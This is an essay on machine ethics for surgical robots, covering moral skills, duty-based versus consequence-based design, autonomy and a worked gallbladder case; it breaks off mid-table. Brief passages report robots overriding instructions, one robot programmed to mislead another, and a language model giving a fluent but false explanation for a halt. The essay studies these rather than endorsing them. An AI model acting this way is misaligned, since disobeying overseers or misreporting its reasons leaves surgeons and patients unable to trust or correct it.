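# Machine ethics for surgical robots: moral skills, duties, consequences and autonomy

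## Surgical robots and the ethical questions asked about them

A surgical robot is a machine that moves instruments in a patient's body, under a surgeon's control or partly on its own. Commercial models have existed since the 1990s. Most writing on their ethics concerns the people around them, including whether patients benefit and who is responsible for mistakes. Machine ethics instead studies whether and how machines can make moral decisions, and by what standards. Machine medical ethics applies that study to machines that diagnose, treat or care for patients. For a surgical robot, the problem is how it should choose when every available movement carries some risk to the patient.

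### What surgical robots do

Most surgical robots in hospitals are teleoperated. A surgeon at a console moves two hand controls, and the robot reproduces those movements with small instruments inserted through short incisions. The best known is da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. Intuitive (2026) counted 12,094 installed da Vinci systems at the end of September 2026, 12% more than a year earlier.

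The surgeon chooses where a teleoperated robot cuts, but the robot modifies the surgeon's movements before they reach the tissue. In their systematic review, *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2025) point out that these robots suppress the tremor of the surgeon's hand and that some newer ones restrict the path an instrument can take.

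With ROBODOC, a robot for hip and knee replacement, the surgeon makes the decisions before the operation, using a scan of the patient's bone, and the robot then mills the bone to that plan. UPI (1992) reported the robot's first operation on a person, a 64-year-old man with osteoarthritis, in November 1992. It was the first of ten test operations that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. Until then, surgeons had hollowed out the bone with a mallet and a chisel-like rod, which left a cavity that fitted the implant imperfectly. ROBODOC carved the cavity to the implant's exact dimensions.

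Registration, the delicate step between planning and cutting, is how the robot locates the real bone. It is needed because the plan uses the coordinates of the scan, while the robot moves in its own. The first ROBODOC relied on pins that surgeons implanted in the patient as markers. According to *ROBODOC achieves pinless registration*, a later version called DigiMatch used no pins and instead matched points digitized from the bone. If registration goes wrong, a robot of this kind will mill the planned shape in the wrong place.

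Bone suits this way of working because it is rigid, so it looks much the same on the day of the operation as it did on the scan. Soft tissue stretches, bleeds and swells, so a plan made in advance goes out of date soon after the first incision. A robot that operated on soft tissue by itself, as some experimental machines now do, would have to make choices that nobody had settled beforehand.

### Bendel's four questions

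*Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015) is, by its editors' account, the first collection to treat such choices in detail. Its twenty chapters are by philosophers, computer scientists and clinicians, who disagree about which ethical theory should constrain a medical machine, or whether it needs one at all. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson give a healthcare robot a set of duties to weigh, while Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock reply that a utilitarian machine can do equally well. The editors' chapter combines several theories in one program, and Christopher Santos-Lang prefers teams of machines that differ from one another. Other chapters cover law, robot rights, emotion and consciousness. Most of the examples come from care and counselling, and surgery gets less attention.

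The chapter that does take up surgery is by Oliver Bendel, who works on information systems and ethics at a Swiss university of applied sciences. Bendel (2015), in *Surgical, Therapeutic, Nursing and Sex Robots in Machine and Information Ethics*, puts four general questions about the surgical robot:

1. On moral skills: "Should the surgical robot have moral skills, and if so, what skills?"
2. On duties and consequences: should it "follow defined duties only (deontological ethics)", or should a robot "be able to estimate the consequences of its actions (consequentialist ethics)" and to "weigh pros and cons in decision-making"?
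3. On other theories: "Do other normative models apply, for instance, a materialistic concept?"
4. On independence from the surgeon: "How autonomous should it be?"

The second question contains two terms that recur throughout the subject. In deontological ethics, whether an act is right depends on duties and prohibitions that good results alone do not override. In consequentialist ethics, it depends only on how good or bad the act's results are. Utilitarianism, the most familiar form of consequentialism, is based on the total wellbeing of everyone affected. Suppose a false but soothing answer would do a frightened patient more good than the truth. A deontologist who believes there is a duty not to lie will tell her the truth anyway. A consequentialist will first ask how each answer would affect her and her later trust in the hospital.

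Bendel then asks narrower questions: whether the robot may refuse to operate under certain circumstances, whether it must express concerns of its own and report unforeseen events, and whether an autonomous robot needs a human surgeon to assist it in some situations. Separate questions about liability, communication among the staff and the price of the machines concern the humans and belong to other branches of ethics.

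He admits that he asks far more questions than he answers, and remarks that questions can lead to knowledge even without answers. He comes closest to taking a position when he considers what a machine can process. He writes that a duty or a rule laid down in advance is easy, since engineers can teach a machine to tell the truth, or to brake for an animal or a person in its way. He leaves open whether a machine can do more than follow such instructions, and in particular whether it can consider the consequences of its actions and act responsibly. He seems to doubt it but gives no argument, and the doubt is hard to reconcile with his conclusion a few lines later that the classic normative models, including Aristotle's and Kant's, seem "generally amenable for machine processing". In his examples of easy duties, the machine can also use a sensor or a stored fact to determine when the rule applies,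 which works for "brake for an obstacle" but not for "do not harm the patient".

### Principles, agents and two kinds of autonomy

Since the late 1970s, much of medical ethics has used four principles set out by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for patient autonomy, non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice, which covers the fair treatment of patients and the fair sharing of care. Surgery creates tension between non-maleficence and beneficence because a surgeon has to wound patients to help them.

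The four principles have no fixed ranking, and they conflict in ordinary situations. Tatjana Kochetkova, in the opening chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's volume, describes a small humanoid robot that the Andersons programmed to remind patients to take their medicine. If a patient is watching a favourite programme and waves the robot away, beneficence favours a second reminder, while respect for her autonomy favours leaving her alone. On Kochetkova's account, the right response depends on how dangerous it would be to miss the dose. The principles also do not settle the dispute between duties and consequences. An engineer can treat "do not harm" as a prohibition or as an instruction to minimise harm, and the two resulting robots will sometimes act differently on the same patient.

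All this assumes that a machine can have moral skills in some sense. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguished four classes of agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, like a cockpit alarm that warns a pilot when the plane is too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a situation, and works out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts about things); normal adult humans are the main example.

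Every surgical robot is an ethical impact agent. One that filters out tremor for the patient's safety is also an implicit ethical agent, since a machine can belong to more than one class. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) compares explicit ethical agents to a chess program, which represents the position of the pieces, works out the legal moves, and calculates which is most promising. A surgical robot that worked this way would represent the tissue in front of it and the injuries each movement might cause, and would choose its next movement on that basis.

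Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only one of degree. Software that keeps a blade out of a zone around an artery is one such case. It represents which place to avoid but not why the place matters, so it could not judge when entering the zone would be the lesser evil.

Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, because full agency is too ambitious a goal and implicit agency is not ambitious enough. Kochetkova agrees in the case of medicine and adds the practical reason that a full moral agent would have rights, so a hospital could no longer use it simply as equipment.

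Some philosophers suspect that machine ethics rests on a confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* contains a version of this worry. In a weak sense, "machine ethics" means little more than product safety, and nobody would say that a safe product has ethics. In a strong sense, the term may describe machines that do not exist. This seems a fair complaint about the label, but it matters less for the practical problem, since a robot that must choose between two incisions still needs some standard for choosing.

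"Autonomy" has two meanings here. Patient autonomy is the patient's right to decide about his or her own body, and it deserves protection. Machine autonomy is how much the robot decides and does without a human command, a technical property that can be good or bad depending on the circumstances. Haltaufderheide and colleagues make the same distinction. They adopt the philosopher Sven Nyholm's definition of machine autonomy as the degree to which a device can represent its surroundings and decide how to reach a goal that someone else has set.

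Machine autonomy is also independent of moral skill. Misselhorn, following Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, contrasts an aircraft's autopilot, which has plenty of autonomy and little or no sensitivity to ethical matters, with MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, for which the reverse is true. ROBODOC resembles the autopilot because it mills bone without a hand on the cutter but cannot assess whether it ought to continue. Answering Bendel's question about autonomy therefore does not answer his question about moral skills. Even a robot with both might properly have to defer to a person. Moor observes that a machine could be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, and she would still be justified in wanting to choose it herself.

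### How much of the debate concerns the robot's own decisions

Few writers on the ethics of surgical robots have taken up Bendel's questions. Haltaufderheide and colleagues searched eight databases in January 2023 and found 1,723 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 160 texts in full and kept 66, published between 2000 and 2022. They sorted the arguments into seven strands: harms and benefits, responsibility and control, the relationship between professional and patient, surgical training, justice, the introduction of new procedures, and economic pressures.

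None of the seven is about how a robot should decide. The closest is responsibility and control, which is mainly about who is to blame and who should pay when a patient is harmed, and what surgeons owe their patients before and during a robotic operation. The reviewers' table of topics lists machine ethics for two records, Bendel's chapter and a 2020 chapter by van der Waa and colleagues on moral decisions in teams of humans and machines. Four more entries mention robot ethics, roboethics or moral agency, so even a generous count gives only six of the 66 records. Neither machine-ethics chapter is among the 21 records that the reviewers graded as higher quality.

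The review's method partly explains this. To stay close to existing technology, the review excluded papers that dealt solely with hypothetical arrangements such as fully autonomous surgery, and a paper about a robot's own choices is quite likely to be of that sort. The exclusion was also hard to apply, because the papers were meant to be sorted by the robot's level of autonomy and many were vague about which robot they meant. The count is good evidence that the debate about robots already in hospitals leaves out the robot's decisions, but it cannot show how much philosophers have written about future robots.

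Differences in how writers see the robot may also be part of the explanation. Those who see it as a tool tend to think it raises few new ethical problems beyond its risks and benefits, because the surgeon remains in full control. Others describe it as a mediator that stands between surgeon and patient and changes what the surgeon can do. Haltaufderheide and colleagues regard the two views as complementary, but they argue that the tool view becomes inadequate as the robot does more on its own.

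### The gallbladder case

The gallbladder case is an invented operation for trying out each way of deciding. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. To remove it, a surgeon must cut the cystic duct, the short tube that joins it to the main bile duct. That duct carries bile from the liver to the gut and must stay whole. Severe inflammation can make the tissue swell and stick together until the two ducts are hard to tell apart.

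In the case, a robot removing a gallbladder must now cut the cystic duct, but inflammation hides the anatomy. The robot estimates a 95% probability that it has found the right duct and a 5% probability that it has found the main bile duct instead. Cutting the main bile duct would cause 60 units of harm, where a unit is a common measure for comparing a delay, an incomplete operation and an injury. The robot has three options.

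| Option | Sure cost | Chance of cutting the main bile duct |
|---|---|---|
| A: cut now | none | 5% |
| B: remove only part of the gallbladder | 4 units | none |
| C: call a surgeon | 1 unit, for the delay | 1% |

All the numbers are invented, and the case leaves out other risks of a real operation, such as bleeding.

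## Whether a surgical robot should have moral skills, and which

The gallbladder case already contains moral judgments, though none of them came from the robot. The 5% chance of cutting the wrong duct is an estimate about anatomy, which a better camera might improve. The 60 units of harm reflect someone's judgment that cutting the main bile duct is fifteen times as bad as leaving part of the gallbladder behind, and no camera could check that. Moral competence covers noticing a moral consideration, judging it, acting on it and explaining it. Bendel first asks how much of this the robot itself should be able to do.

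### The parts of moral competence

The psychologist Bertram Malle divides moral competence into five parts, which Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, lists as a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral thought and feeling, the choice of an action, and communication about moral matters. Malle had social robots in mind, such as carers and teachers. To see what these parts would mean in surgery, suppose a patient has agreed to have her gallbladder removed. Halfway through the operation, the robot's camera shows a small growth on her bowel, and the planning software adds a step to cut it out, which she has not agreed to.

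A norm is a shared rule about what people should do in a given setting, such as the rule that surgeons do only what the patient has consented to unless waiting would endanger her. Malle, in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), speculates that people know more norms than they know words of their own language. He also thinks that a robot with a limited role could manage with far fewer, since a robot in a senior home need not know how to behave in a kindergarten. A surgical robot's role is narrower still, but it would have difficulty judging when an exception to the consent rule applies. A growth that is bleeding heavily endangers the patient now, while one that only looks suspicious can wait until the surgeon has talked to her, and surgeons will disagree about some of the cases in between.

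A moral vocabulary contains words for norms ("honesty"), for breaches of them ("wrong") and for responses to breaches ("blame"). In the operating theatre, useful words would include "consent", "refused" and "emergency", and each would have to connect with something the robot can check. For "consent", that means a record of what the patient agreed to that software can compare with the next planned step. The robot also needs the vocabulary to understand what people say. If a new step is proposed and the surgeon remarks that the patient "didn't want anything else done", the robot should treat the remark as an objection to that step.

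What Malle calls moral cognition is mainly moral judgment, the recognition that an event breaks a norm. Malle believes a robot could do this without emotions. *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, by Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, lists nine open questions for robot builders, starting with how a robot could detect a morally charged situation. Detection is fairly easy in the case of the growth, because removing it is a named procedure that does not appear on the consent form. The gallbladder case is harder because the patient agreed to have the cystic duct cut, and the step is a moral matter only because the robot is unsure which duct it has found.

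The robot must then choose an action. It might leave the growth alone, photograph it and finish the agreed operation. Malle says empathy helps people balance their own goals against the norms, and he suggests that robots will need less of it because they have no selfish goals. That seems too hasty for surgery, because software that scores an operation by its speed or completeness has goals of a sort, and these can conflict with the patient's interests much as selfish goals do.

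The last skill is communication. If the robot explains that the next step is outside the patient's consent, the surgeon knows what to check, which would be unclear from an error code alone. In experiments with mixed teams of humans and robots, Schermerhorn and Scheutz found that people accepted a robot's disobedience in the interest of the team's goal, as long as the robot justified it. Those teams were not surgical, and a surgeon in the middle of a dissection may be less accepting.

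Since Malle drew up his list, large language models have made vocabulary and communication the easier parts, and the worry has shifted to the reasons behind what a model says. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. It credits the distinction to Haas and colleagues (2026), who warn of a "facsimile problem" in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. In a surgical robot, for example, an overheating motor could halt the arm, and an attached language model could explain the halt as concern for the patient's consent. The explanation would be fluent and morally sensible, but it would lead the surgeon to check the consent instead of the motor.

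Researchers have begun to measure the difference. According to the same paper, Kilov and colleagues (2025) score how well a model identifies, weighs and combines the morally relevant features of a case, compared with ethicists. Other researchers check whether a model's values stay the same across related judgments and small changes in the prompt. A surgical version of this test might show the robot the same growth under different lighting, or the same consent in different wording, and record whether it stops each time.

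### The case for building moral skills

Scheutz argues that built-in precautions fail in situations their designers did not imagine. In one of his hypothetical examples, a warehouse robot stops abruptly because its obstacle avoidance has detected a worker nearby, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it and is injured. A surgical robot that freezes at any sign of a fault could likewise injure a patient if it froze with a clamp half closed on a bleeding vessel.

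Scheutz examines, one by one, the ways a designer might patch the robot's decision rules. If a rule says "in situation S, do action A" and A is sometimes wrong, the designer can add a list of impermissible actions and let the robot do A only when A is not on the list. In the gallbladder case, a robot with "cut an unidentified duct" on its list would not cut. It would then do nothing while the patient was under anaesthetic with her gallbladder partly detached, and doing nothing can also be wrong.

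So the designer adds "do nothing" to the list of forbidden actions and programs the robot to take the best permissible action, meaning the best one that is available in S and not on the list. This fails when no action is permissible. A list strict enough to forbid any harm would rule out all three options in the gallbladder case, since cutting risks the main bile duct, partial removal leaves the operation incomplete and calling a surgeon takes time. The rule then returns no action, so the robot does nothing, even though doing nothing is forbidden.

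The next patch lets the robot pick the action with the highest utility, a number for how desirable the result is. But a utility function written for speed and precision may give an injured bile duct no special weight. The designer therefore has to put moral values into the function, and Scheutz thinks this raises new problems. The values may be unknown. Gathering information may carry its own moral risks, as it would in this operation, where dissecting further to see the ducts better can injure them. It is also unclear how the function should combine moral harms with ordinary drawbacks such as time and energy use. His example is a robot that waits for help instead of carrying a badly wounded person to hospital, because carrying takes too much energy. Giving too much weight to operating time could distort a surgical robot's choice in the same way.

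Even a good moral utility function would leave dilemmas in which acting and not acting both do harm. Scheutz imagines a care robot that must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. The patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a drug that the robot knows would be harmless, but the wireless connection is down. The robot must either break its instructions or let the patient suffer needlessly. Scheutz thinks a human carer would reason about duties and norms, perhaps be moved by empathy, and be ready to justify the breach afterwards.

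The surgical counterpart is a robot that chooses option C and gets no answer. A hospital could prevent this by refusing to start the robot unless a surgeon is within reach, and adding a second communication line is easier than developing a theory of justified disobedience. The case is therefore a weaker argument for moral reasoning than it seems. Sudden bleeding is a better example, because the harm grows while the robot waits, and even an attentive surgeon may take several seconds to understand the situation and take over.

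Susan and Michael Anderson, in *Robot Be Good*, point out that robots making their own decisions may meet ethical dilemmas even in seemingly everyday situations. They want such machines to hold general ethical principles, because a principle can apply to cases that no programmer thought of and the machine can cite it when asked for a reason. This helps only if the robot recognises the facts that make the principle apply. Some patients have an extra bile duct in an unusual place. A robot that mistakes it for scar tissue will cut it without registering any breach of its principle about avoiding serious harm, however good that principle is.

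### Whether safety engineering is enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the fullest attack on this programme in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They reject each of the reasons that researchers commonly give for building artificial moral agents, including preventing harm, winning public trust and improving on human moral reasoning. They also call for a moratorium on selling these machines.

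Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer the argument from harm by saying that making machines safe is enough to prevent harm, so the machines don't need to be moral. Formosa and Ryan, in their point-by-point reply, *Making Moral Machines*, report the example of a lift door that might close on someone. A sensor solves the problem, and nobody would think of giving the lift moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply to the argument that robots have become too complex to predict by saying that engineers should restrict where the robots operate. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go, could not predict its next move, but this raised no moral problem because it could only play Go.

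The disagreement is partly about how to define an artificial moral agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define it as a robot whose moral reasoning goes beyond decisions about safety and security. In their reply, Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019) also include machines that are only implicitly ethical. Under this wider definition, a surgical robot with a well-designed emergency stop already qualifies, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins would not object to such a robot.

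The remaining disagreement is about whether safety alone can always settle what a machine should do. Formosa and Ryan think it cannot when the machine's inaction would allow harm, when the machine must weigh the safety of two or more people, or when safety conflicts with another value such as a patient's autonomy. They add that moral skills are called for only if passing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. A self-driving car in an emergency meets these conditions, as does a robot that must share out scarce medicines in real time, but a toaster meets none of them.

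In surgery, inaction allows harm whenever a vessel starts to bleed. Surgery rarely requires weighing one person's safety against another's, because there is normally only one patient, although surgery on an unborn child involves two. Conflicts between safety and the patient's wishes are common. For example, a patient who has refused blood transfusion is at greater risk from a bleed and may reasonably want a more cautious operation. Surgical robots differ from cars on the added condition, because a surgeon is usually in the room and most choices during an operation can wait a minute. Formosa and Ryan's test therefore supports moral skills in a surgical robot less often than their three cases alone would suggest.

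A safety feature can also involve a moral choice. Suppose a surgical robot's software never lets the blade come within three millimetres of an artery. In most operations this is only a safety feature, and calling it moral would add nothing to the engineering. But if a tumour lies against the artery, keeping that distance leaves some of the cancer behind. Whether the limit is right then depends on how much risk of bleeding is worth accepting to lower the risk that the cancer returns, and patients differ about that. Whoever set the limit made that decision for all of them in advance, probably without meaning to.

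The code is the same in both operations, so it is not very useful to ask whether it is "really" about morality or safety. The operations do differ in what the robot has to represent and how it can be tested. If the limit may sometimes give way, either a surgeon must be able to lift it or the robot must store the reason for it along with the reasons that can outweigh it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses the second approach in a simulated delivery robot, which learns by trial and reward. The robot must not push people off a bridge, but it may have to risk doing so to save someone from drowning. Its designers can teach it to rank reasons so that rescue overrides certain safety constraints. Testing is also harder when the limit can give way. An engineer can measure whether the blade stayed three millimetres away, but to test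 whether the robot was right to go closer, someone must first say what the right answer was, and surgeons may not agree.

### Keeping robots out of moral situations

Sharkey thinks that researchers often use the word "moral" for what is really safety. For example, Alan Winfield and colleagues (2014) built what they called a minimally ethical robot. It used an internal simulator to predict where it and other robots, which stood in for humans, were heading, and it moved to block any that were about to fall into a "hole". When two of them headed for the hole at once, the robot sometimes dithered between them, because its programmers had given it no order of priority. Sharkey considers this collision avoidance. She adds that Winfield and a colleague later programmed a robot to mislead the one it was supposed to help, and concluded that this was just as easy as programming it to help.

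A surgical robot with two bleeding vessels in view might fail to choose between them in the same way. A rule to treat the faster bleed first would fix this. Such a rule is ordinary clinical sense and hardly needs to be called ethics, which supports Sharkey's view. Formosa and Ryan object that greater capability cannot remove every conflict, since sometimes no robot could save everyone. Their objection has less force within a single patient, where ranking problems by medical urgency will usually be enough.

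Sharkey would reserve moral competence for ambiguous situations that depend on understanding the human context and have no single correct answer. She argued in 2017 that robots were nowhere near this competence, so it was more responsible to keep them out of such situations. Her evidence predates today's language models, which discuss human situations far better than anything she examined. Her advice does not depend entirely on that evidence, because a model's skill in discussing a case does not prove that a robot will choose well during an operation.

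Her advice would divide gallbladder surgery between the robot and the surgeon. The robot could free the gallbladder from the liver, which mostly requires an understanding of tissue. The surgeon would choose between cutting now and removing only part of the gallbladder, because that choice depends on how the patient would feel about a second operation. But the scan does not show when the surgeon will need to take over. That becomes clear only when the robot finds inflamed tissue where it expected two clear ducts. Either a person must watch closely enough to spot that moment, or the robot must recognise it, which is one of the skills on Malle's list. So unless somebody supervises it continuously, a robot seems to need a little moral competence just to stay out of moral situations. At a minimum, it would have to notice the problem, hand over to the surgeon and give the reason. The surgeon could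 still decide what to do next.

Scott Robbins proposes another way to keep the boundary in place, which he calls envelopment. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a closed box, so it never has to avoid hitting the cook. Robbins considers a system enveloped when people know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. Formosa and Ryan reply that enveloping a self-driving car would require roads without pedestrians or human drivers. An operating theatre is much closer to a closed box than a road is, and ROBODOC, which mills rigid bone to a fixed plan, comes close to full envelopment. In soft-tissue surgery, the unexpected input comes from the patient's own anatomy, which no one can exclude.

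The other disputed reasons are weaker in surgery. One is that machines could reason better than people. Formosa and Ryan defend it with the example of a car a split second before a crash, when a human driver can only act on instinct but a computer might weigh the options. Surgeons seldom have so little time. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. This concern applies rather well to surgery, since trainees learn when to stop partly by having to decide. Formosa and Ryan accept the danger but treat it as a reason to choose carefully which decisions to hand over.

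Trust may even be a reason not to give a surgical robot moral skills. Misselhorn agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that people can rely on such machines but not really trust them, because real trust involves holding someone responsible. Reliance depends on predictability, and a robot that always halts at the edge of a forbidden zone is easier to work beside than one that will cross it for a good enough reason.

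Misselhorn also argues that artificial moral agents are inevitable only if people choose to use autonomous machines in areas where moral decisions arise, and that people can still decide about each area. Formosa and Ryan similarly reject blanket arguments for or against such agents and ask which agents suit which contexts. The case for giving a surgical robot more than the minimum moral skills is weak when a surgeon supervises it closely, but gets stronger as supervision loosens.

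### Whether moral expertise requires consciousness

All of this assumes that a machine without feelings could have these skills. Steve Torrance and Ron Chrisley doubt that designers can take this for granted. Their chapter in van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection lists parts of human medical expertise that seem to depend on consciousness: balancing options in a diagnosis, imagining possible courses of action, handling a patient's body sensitively and responding to distress with empathy.

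Consciousness can be functional, meaning its role in directing attention and behaviour, or phenomenal, meaning what an experience feels like. A moral producer is a being whose actions can be morally judged. A moral consumer is a being that others can wrong, which many philosophers think requires the capacity to suffer. A newborn baby is a consumer but not a producer. Whether a surgical robot could be a producer without being a consumer is an open question.

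Torrance and Chrisley define two ways a machine could match a person morally. They write E(b) for the moral evaluation of an act b. A robot is functionally equivalent to a surgeon if, for every act b of hers that is open to evaluation, the robot's corresponding act has the same effects as some act b′ that she performed or could have performed, where E(b′) = E(b). It is genuinely equivalent if its own act, a, merits the same evaluation as hers, so that E(a) = E(b). If a good surgeon would leave the growth on the bowel alone, a robot that leaves it alone with the same effects is functionally equivalent to her in that respect, even if it makes no sense to praise the robot.

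They close with three claims, from strongest to weakest, and say they have not conclusively established any of them. The first is that a machine good enough to replace medical staff, or to supplement them significantly, must be a genuine moral producer and therefore a consumer, which would require phenomenal consciousness. They reason that nobody can reliably take account of pain without knowing at first hand what it is like. The second is that functional equivalence would be enough, but that even this may require some of the conditions for consciousness. The third is that hospital staff should understand how a machine falls short of consciousness, so that they know where their own expertise will matter most.

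A designer could use the second claim, which Torrance and Chrisley illustrate with LIDA, a software architecture modelled on the global workspace theory of consciousness. In LIDA, specialised sub-programs form temporary coalitions that compete to broadcast information to the whole system. In a surgical robot, a process that detects unexpected bleeding could win that competition and interrupt the cutting. Such a structure might be necessary for moral competence without being sufficient for consciousness. Torrance and Chrisley call this middle position "lagom", Swedish for "just the right amount".

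The first claim looks doubtful for surgery. The patient is usually unconscious during the operation, so the robot has no distress to respond to. Empathy matters most beforehand, when someone finds out what the patient fears and what she would accept, and a person can do that and record the answers. ROBODOC moves precisely, and nobody supposes that it feels anything. Operating on soft tissue may require more than precision, but the chapter offers no evidence that it requires feeling. Torrance and Chrisley's argument seems stronger for robots that nurse or counsel.

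There is also disagreement about whether a moral machine would need emotions. Sharkey draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the biology of attachment in mammals, to argue that machines without living bodies have no basis for developing concern for others. Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, denies that morality requires empathy but holds that moral judgment requires emotions. Formosa and Ryan reply that emotions may be useful shortcuts for humans but also lead them astray, and that a machine might do as well by other means. These arguments are about how humans came to be moral, and they leave open what a machine with one narrow job would need.

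### Ethical agency without responsibility

A further objection is that a machine cannot be an ethical agent because no one could hold it responsible. The Andersons answer that moral responsibility and right action usually go together in people but have different requirements. An agent must act intentionally and with free will to be morally responsible for an act, but it needs neither to do what is right in a dilemma and justify it by citing an acceptable principle. A robot that leaves the growth alone and reports that the patient has not consented to its removal has done what is right and justified it, although it makes no sense to blame the robot when it fails.

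Much of the later work accepts the distinction. Misselhorn holds that machines can be moral agents in a functional sense but bear no responsibility, because they lack free will and genuine intentions. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a less demanding sense, borrowed from software engineering, that raises no questions of responsibility or rights.

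Others think this leaves out too much. Sharkey reports an objection by Andreas Matthias to software that checks a military robot's actions against the laws of war. Matthias argues that the software lacks a key ingredient of moral agency because it cannot question its installed program, whereas a soldier can refuse an immoral order. Keith Miller and colleagues say that a machine makes an ethical decision only if it can reconsider the decision afterwards and reprogram itself to do better. This requirement is awkward for surgery, because a hospital would want to test any change in the robot's behaviour before the next patient. The robot could instead record what it did and why, and engineers could revise its program.

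Malle suggests a middle position, in which a robot would not need free will but should be able to receive blame and take it into account in what it does next. A surgical robot could then be corrected without feeling guilt. This might be enough to improve the robot, but it would do little for an injured patient who wants someone to answer for the mistake. Formosa and Ryan point to evidence that people already tend to treat robots as morally responsible when they clearly are not, which can draw blame away from the developers and owners. A hospital that described its robot as an ethical agent would therefore have to tell patients clearly that this does not transfer any responsibility to the robot.

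## Following fixed duties

To make a surgical robot respect a duty, a designer must state the duty as a rule, translate the rule into conditions that the robot's sensors can check, make the software reject every action that breaks the rule, and provide a way to choose among the remaining actions. The rule then works as a hard constraint, which the software may not violate whatever the expected benefit.

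In the gallbladder case, the duty might be "do not cut the main bile duct". The robot cannot check this directly, because its software can only estimate from camera images how likely a tube is to be one duct or the other. The designer therefore substitutes a rule that the robot may cut only what it has identified with at least 99.5% confidence. The robot has identified the cystic duct with only 95% confidence, so the rule forbids option A, cutting now. It allows option B, partial removal, assuming that this cuts only the gallbladder and that the robot can recognise the gallbladder. It also allows option C, calling a surgeon, but gives no reason to prefer either B or C.

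A second rule could fill the gap, for example by requiring the robot to call a surgeon whenever a rule blocks the planned step. The robot would then choose C, even if the nearest surgeon were an hour away. It could avoid that problem by comparing the likely results of B and C, but it would then be estimating consequences as well as following duties.

The rule allows option C, which still carries a 1% chance that the main bile duct gets cut, only because it is worded to cover just the robot's own cuts. A rule that kept the risk to the duct below 0.5%, whoever makes the cut, would forbid both A and C and leave only B. Deontologists usually favour the narrower kind of rule, which restricts each agent's own actions. The patient has no such preference, and a robot could obey the narrower rule by handing over every risky step without making her much safer.

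The translation can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the software is right only 97% of the time when it reports 99.5% confidence. The robot will then follow its rule and still cut the wrong structure in up to 3% of such cases, six times as often as the designer intended to allow. Bendel's remark that a machine can easily process a duty is true of deleting forbidden actions, but not of the translation that comes before it.

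### Decision trees

Bendel's own example of a duty-following machine, described in *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017), is a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. The paper sets out the robot's decisions as an annotated decision tree. The robot first checks whether anything is in its path. If so, it checks whether the thing is an animal and, if it is, how big. A cat is too large to suck in, but for a ladybird the robot must stop and, if necessary, tell the user. To recognise a ladybird, it combines a colour sensor, a search for the pattern of spots and image recognition of the whole animal, since a piece of pizza may also be red with spots.

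The annotations distinguish this from an ordinary flow chart. Each branching point can carry numbered comments explaining the moral, cost or safety reasons for it. In a surgical tree, the question "is this duct identified with at least 99.5% confidence?" could have one note reading "cutting the main bile duct causes lasting injury" and another reading "stopping prolongs the anaesthetic". A surgeon who disagreed with the robot could then find the exact branch and the reason they disputed.

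In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino argue that people can trust an autonomous robot only if its decisions are predictable beforehand and explainable afterwards. They regard this predictability and explainability as the main advantage of fixed rules. Both are difficult to achieve if a robot keeps changing how it makes decisions, as a learning system may.

Bendel concedes that the moral assumptions in his decision tree are crude and that many people would rather have their spiders vacuumed up. He doesn't think this matters, because buyers can choose a machine that suits their morality. That answer works for a vacuum cleaner but not for a surgical robot, because the hospital chooses the robot but the patient is the one operated on. A decision tree also covers only the situations its designer included. Bendel claims only that simple moral machines can decide properly in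 situations that are not very complex.

### Proving that an action is permissible

A deontic logic is a formal language for obligation, permission and prohibition. A robot can use one to derive what it may do from general principles instead of looking up a branch. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible under an ethical code that humans have chosen. They also want robots to carry out every relevant obligation, except where there are ties or conflicts.

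Humans first write the code in ordinary language and then translate it into formulas. They add general truths, such as those about the order of events in time, and local facts, such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then checks whether all this implies that a proposed action is permissible. If it cannot reach a verdict, the robot pauses and consults people. In the gallbladder case, this would serve as a built-in tie-break, since the robot would call a surgeon if the code did not settle the choice between B and C.

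Their worked example has two robots in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover, and the other a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug. The first robot could end life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and the second could delay the drug to save money. Bringsjord and his co-authors write four candidate codes and use the prover to check whether each one guarantees the best outcome, in which neither robot does wrong.

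| Code | What it requires | Best outcome guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | No |
| J* | End life support and delay the drug | No |
| O | Do not delay the drug | No |
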